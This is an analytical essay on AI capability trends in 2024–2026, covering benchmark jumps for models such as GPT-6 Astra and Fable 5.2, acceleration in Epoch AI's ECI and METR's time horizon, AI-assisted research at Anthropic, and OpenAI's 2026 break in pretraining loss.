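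The software results agree with Lee's breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's score of 170 on the mathematics index was about four months ahead of the general trend at the time, while its 164 on the software index was about a month behind. The weakness in software apparently lasted through later updates. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall on 206 tasks in 11 domains, but still poor at software engineering.

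### Did Fable 5.2's record come from many benchmarks?

Epoch AI first gave Astra an ECI of 166 and later raised it to 169. Switching to a Bayesian method changed strong models' scores by only about a point on average, so newer test results probably account for some of the three-point increase. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. We can compare these scores with the trend Epoch AI fitted before Astra's release.

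| Model | Date | ECI | Trend | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | 3 months |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5 months |

Fable 5.2 just misses the six-month threshold. It is also at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, which ran from about 164 to 174 on the release date. Bogaart and colleagues call the increase notable but caution that it is a single data point.

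A model can score higher on the ECI without improving on many benchmarks, because saturated benchmarks carry little weight in the index. If benchmarks have equal slopes and equal numbers of questions, the information each one provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's score. Twelve benchmarks at 98% would together provide slightly less information than one at 50%. A model needs results on only four benchmarks to receive an ECI score, so a record could depend largely on a few hard tests.

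Anthropic's launch scores suggest that Fable 5.2's gains were fairly broad but far from uniform. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) highlights the largest gains over Fable 5.1, which was two months older. The score on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, equivalent to seven months of progress. The simulated robotics score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, equivalent to more than nine months of progress, which counts as a jump. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table, equivalent to five months of progress.

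Other abilities moved less. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, compared with 45.5% for the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, was roughly level with Opus 5.5 at finding software vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reads the biology results as a modest improvement. According to the system card quoted there, the model overestimated how novel its minor variations on existing work were, as earlier models had.

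Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts a lead over competitors on 13 of 15 score lines, though several lines have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The count is not strong evidence of a broad jump, because a model can lead on 13 lines by a point each without jumping on any of them. A model can also set a record and still fall short in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

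### Why published scores make jumps look broader

Developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs 60 tests on a model that is exactly on trend overall, with residuals that follow a normal distribution. If the developer publishes the best 30, nearly all of them will be above the trend, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations.

OpenAI's table also has scores for two of Anthropic's models, which helps check for selective reporting. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all 31 tests. On the 15 tests with scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newer model did better on nine, the same on one and worse on five. Fable 5.1 may have been a smaller upgrade, but OpenAI also had no reason to leave out tests on which a competitor's model got worse. The table has no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid professional work. It does include Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which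 rose only from 60.9 for Sol to 61.2 for Astra. Epoch AI reduces the bias from selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish both good and bad results.

Test settings can also change between models. OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own software setup and got 99.9%, while the benchmark's own testers got 63%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Even 63% would be a jump of about 18 months. Sol scored 5.5% on a new set of browser vulnerabilities, partly because of a limit on the number of steps. With fewer such limits it scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's gain from 14 months to just under ten.

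Safeguards can instead hide gains. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to the weaker Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions. The published score therefore combined results from both models. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was not available for independent testing.

Old benchmarks can miss a jump because their scores have no room left to rise. Near 100%, a few questions can also decide whether a gain counts as a jump. FrontierMath Tier 4 appears to have about 41 problems, judging from its scores. One more mistake would have cut Astra's gain there from about 13 months to eight, which is right at the threshold.

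New benchmarks tend to have the reverse problem, because their makers often select questions that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the benchmark keeps only the 70 or so it gets wrong. The model starts at 0% on those questions, but it would score about 30% if it tried them again. A slightly better successor would score a little above 30%, which would look like a huge leap from 0%.

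Long gaps between releases also make jumps look larger. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86%, which looks like a sudden doubling if we ignore the models in between. By the measure used here, the gain amounted to 29 months of progress over a 34-month period.

The table below combines the results. "Gain" means an ordinary gain, "none" means no clear improvement, and a dash means the scores above don't cover the domain. GPT-3's jump is relative to model size, GPT-4's marks are based on a one-year gap, and o3's are based on the faster trend. With the shorter gap, GPT-4 would also have jumped in software, general knowledge and reading. The majority for o1 would disappear if questions with images counted as a separate domain.

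| Domain | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 | o3 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Jump | Jump | Jump | Gain | Jump | Jump | – |
| Software | – | Gain | Jump | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Science | – | Jump | Jump | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| General knowledge | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | – | – |
| Reading and long documents | Gain | Gain | – | – | – | Jump | – |
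| Writing | – | None | None | – | – | – | – |
| Computer and office work | – | – | – | None | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Cybersecurity | – | – | – | – | Gain | Jump | None |
| Abstract puzzles | – | – | – | – | – | Gain | – |
| Robotics | – | – | – | – | – | – | Jump |
| **Domains that jumped** | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 5 |

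## Did several measures of AI progress speed up together in 2024 and 2025?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, within about six months of each other. The most likely shared cause is the introduction of reasoning models. But developers sped up at different times, and Anthropic's clearest acceleration didn't come until late 2025. A single cause can look like several unrelated ones if it affects developers at different times.

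### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. A curve that can bend upwards will fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because the straight line is a special case of it. Epoch AI therefore compared curves by how well they predicted later scores not used in the fit.

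The eight candidates were a single straight line through all the data, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, and five smooth curves that steepen over time. The curves ranged from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

For the ECI, Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated both steps until it ran out of data. It also checked whether dropping any one observation changed which curve performed best, and reran the test with different selections of models, such as only those that set records.

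The pair of lines predicted best across the first three measures, but a single straight line did best on WeirdML. Several smooth curves also did well on individual measures. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that the change was sudden. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because no reasoning models existed in June 2024 and a forecaster then wouldn't have known to split the data that way.

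The label "reasoning" also covers several changes. Within the same few months, developers started to use much more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing time per answer, and trained them to write out intermediate steps. Even a clean break in the trend wouldn't show which of these changes mattered most.

### A one-off rise and a steeper slope

According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the best models have improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fitting separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models in the same data distinguishes a one-off rise in scores from a change in the rate of progress. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning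 rate.

The gap then grew by 7.8 points a year. After about seven months, the steeper slope had added as much as the initial jump, and by June 2026 it had added nearly three times as much.

The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence for the steeper slope. GPT-4's long early lead makes the non-reasoning line much flatter. Without GPT-4, the slope for non-reasoning models rises from 6 to about 11 points a year, and the reasoning slope is only 1.3 times as steep. The jump is about five points with or without GPT-4. DeepSeek's models show a similar jump. R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as V3, came out less than four weeks after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher.

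The acceleration may still have been real. Non-reasoning models may also have improved faster in 2024, partly because developers used more reinforcement learning on them.

### One break or two?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI's slope rose by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, although it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also found that the time horizon's slope rose by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon has probably sped up by more than 40% since then. A drop in its doubling time from seven months to three or four would roughly double the slope.

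Reasoning models could still have caused the break dated to April 2024, even though the first of them came out five months later. A fit that requires the two lines to meet can't include a jump, so it tends to start the steeper slope too early. The reasoning and non-reasoning lines described above, for example, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the jump.

Small errors in the scores also move the estimated date. If the slopes are 8 and 15 points a year, shifting either line up or down by one point moves the crossing by about seven weeks. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, runs from 124.2 to 130.7. The horizon's break is even harder to date because its slope changed less. If the doubling time before the break was seven months, a 27% error in all the horizons on one side of the break would move its date by six months.

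The six-month gap is therefore weak evidence of two separate events, and it is reasonable to count the breaks as one. A forecast that uses fixed 12-month periods can still place them in different periods. Both breaks fell in calendar year 2024, but a year running from July to June would separate them. Two events six months apart fall in the same 12-month period for only half of the possible starting dates.

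### OpenAI sped up before Anthropic

The 2024 break looks less general when each developer has its own trend line. In a 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist argues that the break was OpenAI's, and that it became the trend for the best models because OpenAI sped up, overtook its competitors and set most of the records for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up in the same way until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

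As a test of this, the table below gives the slopes, in ECI points per year, of straight lines fitted to each developer's own record scores in Epoch AI's data.

| Developer | 2023 to autumn 2024 | Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to spring or early summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 12 | 19 |

The first two columns support nostalgebraist's argument. OpenAI's slope rose sharply in autumn 2024, while Anthropic's hardly changed, although GPT-4's early lead exaggerates the change in OpenAI's. Anthropic did get a one-off rise from reasoning when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 about four points above the company's earlier trend.

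In the last column, OpenAI seems to have sped up again at about the same time as Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that each company sped up only once. OpenAI's later slope is based on only five models, and random errors of about 1.5 points in each score would make it uncertain by roughly seven points a year in either direction. But GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 in September 2026, from a later version of the index, is almost exactly on the same line. OpenAI therefore probably sped up a second time, though this is far from certain.

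Release schedules also affect these slopes. Google's best score rose by about 18 points a year between September 2024 and November 2025, then by less than two points in total up to July 2026. Most of the Google models released in the spring and summer of 2026 were from its smaller Flash series, so the flat period may be a poor measure of how quickly its research was advancing.

### Late reinforcement learning or help from AI?

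METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

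METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break couldn't simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break in 2024 to AI assistance, because coding agents were not good enough then. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude this explanation, since a developer can shift compute into reinforcement learning, or use it better, without increasing the total any faster.

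Cotra (2026) offers a partial reply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra argues that the acceleration may have started for several reasons, but that AI assistance is probably the main reason it continues. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

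AI would have to help researchers a great deal to double the pace of progress. Suppose growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate. Efficiency must then grow three times as fast to double the total. If research output depends equally on labour and experimental compute, tripling output with the same compute requires nine times as much labour. Cotra puts this multiple at four to nine at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten now. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity.

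Grendel1209 (2026) objects in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI has comparable models and should be getting a similar boost. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI tokens about tenfold after July 2026, and lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. A shortage of chips could explain that, and researchers could still learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. The rise in OpenAI's ECI slope since late 2025 also counts against the objection, though it came before most of this increase in token use.

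Published scores alone are fairly ambiguous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Refits by dprkay, which include those models, suggest both a jump and faster progress. Even allowing for a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.69 times the earlier one if it starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it.

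When METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's acceleration would look larger than it was.

The late spread of reinforcement learning could plausibly explain why Anthropic began to accelerate, and AI assistance better explains why two companies kept accelerating in 2026. There is far too little public evidence to support a figure as specific as 80%.

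### One shock, several dates

The first reasoning models show how a common shock can spread. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google followed in January 2025, and Anthropic in February. All four developers released reasoning models within about five months, but annual records would put OpenAI's jump in 2024 and the other three in 2025.

A delay like this can greatly reduce the correlation in annual data. Suppose a new method appears in one year out of ten, on a random date, and a second developer always copies it five months later. Both developers jump in the same calendar year only 58% of the time, and the correlation between their yearly jumps is about 0.57. If copying takes a full year, the correlation falls to zero, even though the first developer's jumps still cause all of the second's.

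When a method spreads slowly between developers, it can also raise different capability domains at different times. If OpenAI holds the records in mathematics and Anthropic holds them in software, a method that takes a year to spread from OpenAI to Anthropic will raise the mathematics record one year and the software record the next. A forecaster who looks only at jumps within the same year would conclude that the two domains are independent. A two-year period would catch both jumps only about half the time, so the forecaster should also check whether jumps in one series tend to follow jumps in another.

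Counting each arrival of the same method as a new shock would overstate how often shocks happen. The ECI data cover about five years. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's break in late 2025 was a delayed copy of OpenAI's, those years contain one common shock, a rate of about 20% a year. If METR is right that AI assistance was a separate cause, they contain two, or about 40% a year. Both rates are very uncertain because they are based on so few events.

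### Do the measures confirm each other?

Several measures could speed up together because they share tasks, scales or a bias in the choice of benchmarks. In that case, three accelerating measures would be much weaker evidence than they appear.

The ECI and the time horizon share few tasks. METR calculates the horizon from over a hundred software tasks in HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA. These tasks could make up only a small part of the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks. The mathematics index overlaps more with the ECI, since both use FrontierMath. The three measures that sped up are therefore closer to two separate pieces of evidence than three.

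The ECI and the mathematics index also share a scale. Epoch AI fixes each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at the same score on both indexes, so both must rise by an average of about 18 points a year between those two models. That match has no significance for a forecast. Fixing two points only shifts and stretches a scale, which can't bend a straight trend. The S-shaped formula behind the scores could bend one, but Epoch AI used nearly the same formula for WeirdML, whose trend stayed straight. The choice of scale is therefore not a convincing explanation for the acceleration.

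The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern. Developers train models on the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks, and benchmark makers look for tasks that current models can almost do. dprkay suggests that this could push index scores towards straight lines whatever the true rate of progress. Both groups also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the acceleration could be real but concentrated in such tasks, even though it appears in several measures.

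Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in practice. But a constant factor of 33 would raise the whole trend by about five doublings without changing its slope, so it couldn't create a break in it.

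Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. This finding is more relevant because it concerns the rate of progress. However, it covers only a few months, long after the 2024 breaks, and the comparison uses extrapolated horizons instead of ones METR measured directly.

A shared bias can greatly weaken the evidence from two matching breaks. Suppose a real acceleration has an 80% chance of causing a break in each measure, and each measure has a 10% chance of showing a false break when progress hasn't changed. If the errors are independent, breaks in both measures are 64 times as likely under a real acceleration (0.64 ÷ 0.01). If false breaks always occur in both measures together, the ratio is only 6.4. The ECI and the time horizon share few tasks, but they test many of the same models and both favour checkable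 work, so the strength of the evidence from their agreement probably falls between these two cases.

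## Why did pretraining loss break its trend in 2026 when capability indexes did not?

In February 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall about seven times as fast as before, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up to match. If one basic ability drove all the others, such a large change in pretraining loss, the most direct measure of that ability, should have come with faster growth in the indexes. The most likely explanation is that pretraining is only one of at least two sources of general capability, and that it had contributed little at OpenAI since 2023.

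### Loss as the common factor itself

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate log-perplexity. After seeing "I really like", the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, here "chocolate", averaged over all the tokens in the text. A model that gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% would have a log-perplexity of 1.07, the same as if it had given each of them 34%.

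A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Pachocki argues that modern AI's techniques for different skills mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one compressor on a very large body of text. If Pachocki is right, researchers could directly measure something close to the common factor behind benchmark scores, which they normally infer from correlations.

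According to the AI tools company Weights & Biases, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described pretraining as compression and relied on loss on held-out internal code more than on standard benchmarks. Weights & Biases also says that a small improvement in loss can produce a disproportionately large change in what a model can do.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's figures. The middle columns below convert them into more familiar units.

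| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 | Further transformative capabilities, still to come |

A compressed file would be 23% smaller at a loss of 0.76 than at 0.99, so the steps are larger than they look. But even a perfect forecast of loss would leave open which abilities will appear at which level, and therefore which domains will jump. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted this.

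### How sharp was the break?

Pachocki published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted their two-part line to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and the later part falls 7.1 times as steeply as the earlier one. By mid-November, nine months after the break, the fitted loss was about 0.10 below the extension of the earlier line, a gap equal to four and a half years of progress at the old rate.

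The ratio is less certain than the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish account of METR's work. The ratio varies widely because it divides by the earlier slope, which is close to zero. If the later slope stays at 0.156 a year, earlier slopes of 0.039 and 0.016 give ratios of four and ten, but the difference between the slopes only ranges from 0.117 to 0.140 a year.

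Loss didn't fall steadily before 2026 either. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released more than a year later.

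The comparison with the ECI is slightly unfair because the usual ECI trend includes only models that set a record, while METR's line also includes models that did not, such as GPT-5.2. A line through the record losses alone would probably be steeper before 2026, making the break milder.

The METR Capability Index (MCI) appears in Kinniment and colleagues' report on testing models for skills relevant to AI research. According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in the MCI or the ECI at the corresponding time, although it would have expected one because loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

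The absence of a break in the ECI rules out a sevenfold increase in its growth rate, from 14 points a year to about 100, but not a modest one. OpenAI's own ECI slope rose in autumn 2025, though by an uncertain amount, and Anthropic's faster progress on the index began about four months before OpenAI's loss broke its trend.

### Could the test data have produced it?

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. The sample's size probably matters less than it might seem, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually hard sample would raise all the losses but change the differences between models much less. A small sample from one company's code is a bigger problem for generalising to other kinds of text.

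Tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, are another possible source of error. OpenAI changed to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text, so the same total error gives a higher average per token. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. In that case, unless OpenAI corrected for the change, its chart understates progress by about 0.05, more than two years' worth at the earlier rate. Correcting for that would lower METR's ratio to between four and five, but it would not affect the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

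Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have been trained more on code than older ones. This worry is reasonable, because a developer who increased the share of code in the training mix could lower this loss without improving much else. Raschka gives choosing that share as an example of pretraining work that may still bring gains.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* has the best evidence on this question. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nine datasets of code, web text and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the main result was much the same whichever kind Ivanov used.

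That is only moderately reassuring about OpenAI's chart. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and large models predict every kind of text better than small ones, so the correlations would be strong even if some developers had gained an extra 0.05 on code alone. But OpenAI's releases also count against Ord's explanation. If extra training on code had caused the fall in loss, a jump would most likely appear in software, but GPT-6 Astra was slightly behind the general trend in software and ahead of it in mathematics.

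### A backlog of pretraining research

The LessWrong contributor gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then used spare compute for a few larger runs. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the schedule is feasible if some of the runs overlapped.

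The steep fall in loss in 2026 looks like an acceleration partly because loss was so flat in the years just before it. Loss dropped by 0.08 in the year or less between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It then took at least three years to drop another 0.15, from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of no more than 0.05 a year. So on average since GPT-4, OpenAI has reduced its loss more slowly than it did before.

Anthropic's figures give some further support to the backlog explanation. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, and METR added a comparison to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A company without a backlog should show a smaller break. However, the two companies use different test data, so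 their slopes aren't directly comparable. And if Anthropic's loss did fall faster, a backlog at OpenAI can't fully explain the break. More compute or more help from AI could have affected both companies.

If gw's explanation is right, the decline will slow once OpenAI has caught up, because the backlog will have run out. By the definitions used here, the events of 2026 would then be a jump spread over several models, not a trend break. OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that it hadn't finished catching up by November. Pachocki expects more than catching up, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

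Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate two parts of gw's account. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, larger training runs explain their lower losses. If the 2026 models lie below that curve, better methods contributed too.

None of this explains why the capability indexes stayed on trend. A backlog of good pretraining research should have made the new models better at everything, and much better if loss is the common factor.

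### What a model does with its tokens

On 5 December 2026, METR proposed a possible explanation in a short note, a type of publication that gets less review than its research reports. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how efficiently they use many output tokens. Models that get better at this can score higher on benchmarks even when loss hardly changes. The balance between lower loss and better use of output tokens has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly.

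The mechanism is plausible because loss scores a model one token at a time, while a benchmark scores the final answer, which may come after thousands of tokens. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower a model's perplexity. But it can give a model the chance to correct its mistakes before it answers. If a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will solve the problem 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and correct half of its mistakes, that rises to 61%, with no change in how well its base model predicts text.

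We can check whether having two sources of progress would hide a break this large. OpenAI's record ECI scores rose by about 13 points a year before autumn 2025 and 20 points a year afterwards. If pretraining's contribution grew 7.1-fold, as the fall in loss did, the size of its earlier contribution determines how much of each rate came from everything else.

| Pretraining, earlier | Everything else, earlier | Pretraining, after a 7.1-fold rise | Everything else, later |
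|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 12.5 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| 2.8 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

Pretraining can't have contributed more than about 2.8 of the 13 points (a fifth), because a larger contribution would push the later total above 20. The second row needs the fewest coincidences. If pretraining contributed about one point a year, everything else could have continued at nearly the same pace, and the break in loss would have added only about six points a year to the ECI. A change of that size is easy to miss with so few models.

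In the third row, the other sources of progress would have had to slow by half just as pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did. The calculation also assumes that each 0.01 reduction in loss adds the same number of ECI points at every level of loss. If small improvements matter more at lower losses, as Weights & Biases suggests, pretraining's earlier contribution must have been even smaller.

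Rerunning old and new models with the same tight limit on output tokens would test METR's explanation directly. If it is right, scores under that limit should follow loss much more closely, with little acceleration in 2024 and clear acceleration in 2026. The closest existing evidence comes from WeirdML, the restricted coding benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. This evidence is weak, however, because WeirdML doesn't limit how long a model can reason before each attempt.

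### Twenty-two points at the same loss

OpenAI's earlier models show the reverse case. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI released them 11 months apart, but the 22-point gain equals about 19 months of progress at the recent rate. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

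The equal losses are less surprising than they sound, because OpenAI measures loss before reinforcement learning starts. The 22 points are more informative, because they show how much capability a developer can add after pretraining. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but concludes that it leaves out much of what makes models capable.

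Pachocki could accept this evidence and still hold that loss is the basic measure. If later training only brings out ability that pretraining has already created, then the ability behind o3's 22 points was already present in a base model like GPT-4o's. The low losses of 2026 would then reflect ability that developers have not yet learned to use, and the ECI should speed up later as they learn to use it. If reinforcement learning creates ability of its own, which is the more natural reading of Kaplan's evidence, the ECI need not speed up later.

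The 2027 ECI scores should help to settle this. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend in November 2026, but this is at most weak evidence of a delayed acceleration, because it is a single result and comes from Anthropic, whose loss broke its trend less clearly than OpenAI's.

### An estimate from open-weight models

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens at a fixed loss. The sample consisted of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov calculated the base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and then fitted the equation

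ECI = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly rise in ECI among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this holds more widely, freezing every developer's loss at its current level would roughly halve the pace of progress.

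The equation has an R² of 0.90, so loss and release date together account for 90% of the variance in the 19 scores. This doesn't establish that lower loss causes higher scores, or how much loss and date each contribute. Small models tend to have both higher losses and lower scores, so much of the close fit may come from the very wide range of model sizes.

A high R² is also little evidence about jumps, which are part of the 10% of variance that the equation doesn't explain. If the scores have a standard deviation of eight points, the typical error is about 2.5 points, or two months of progress at the best models' recent rate. A release that is surprisingly good for its loss could easily fall within that margin or well outside it.

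The date represents everything other than loss that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, better use of output tokens and training aimed at popular benchmarks. Errors in the loss figures would tend to inflate *c*, because some of the improvement that came from loss would be attributed to the date. There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers who are good at pretraining are probably good at later training too, and some of the effect of that skill is attributed to loss.

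Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and comparing GPT-4o with o3 suggests that the share can differ a lot. At 6.9 points a year, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 over 11 months would have been about six points, but it was 22. Part of the difference arises because Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-off gain from the switch to reasoning. OpenAI had also made little progress in pretraining by then, so later training produced almost all of the gain.

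### How far a jump in loss would carry

Evidence from open-weight models, GPT-4o and o3, and the capability indexes that stayed on trend in 2026 is consistent with general capability having at least two partly separate sources. One is how well the base model predicts text. The other is what developers add afterwards, mainly through reinforcement learning and better use of output tokens, and this may itself be several sources. The two are only partly separate because later training can achieve more with a better base model, and both depend on the same chips and researchers.

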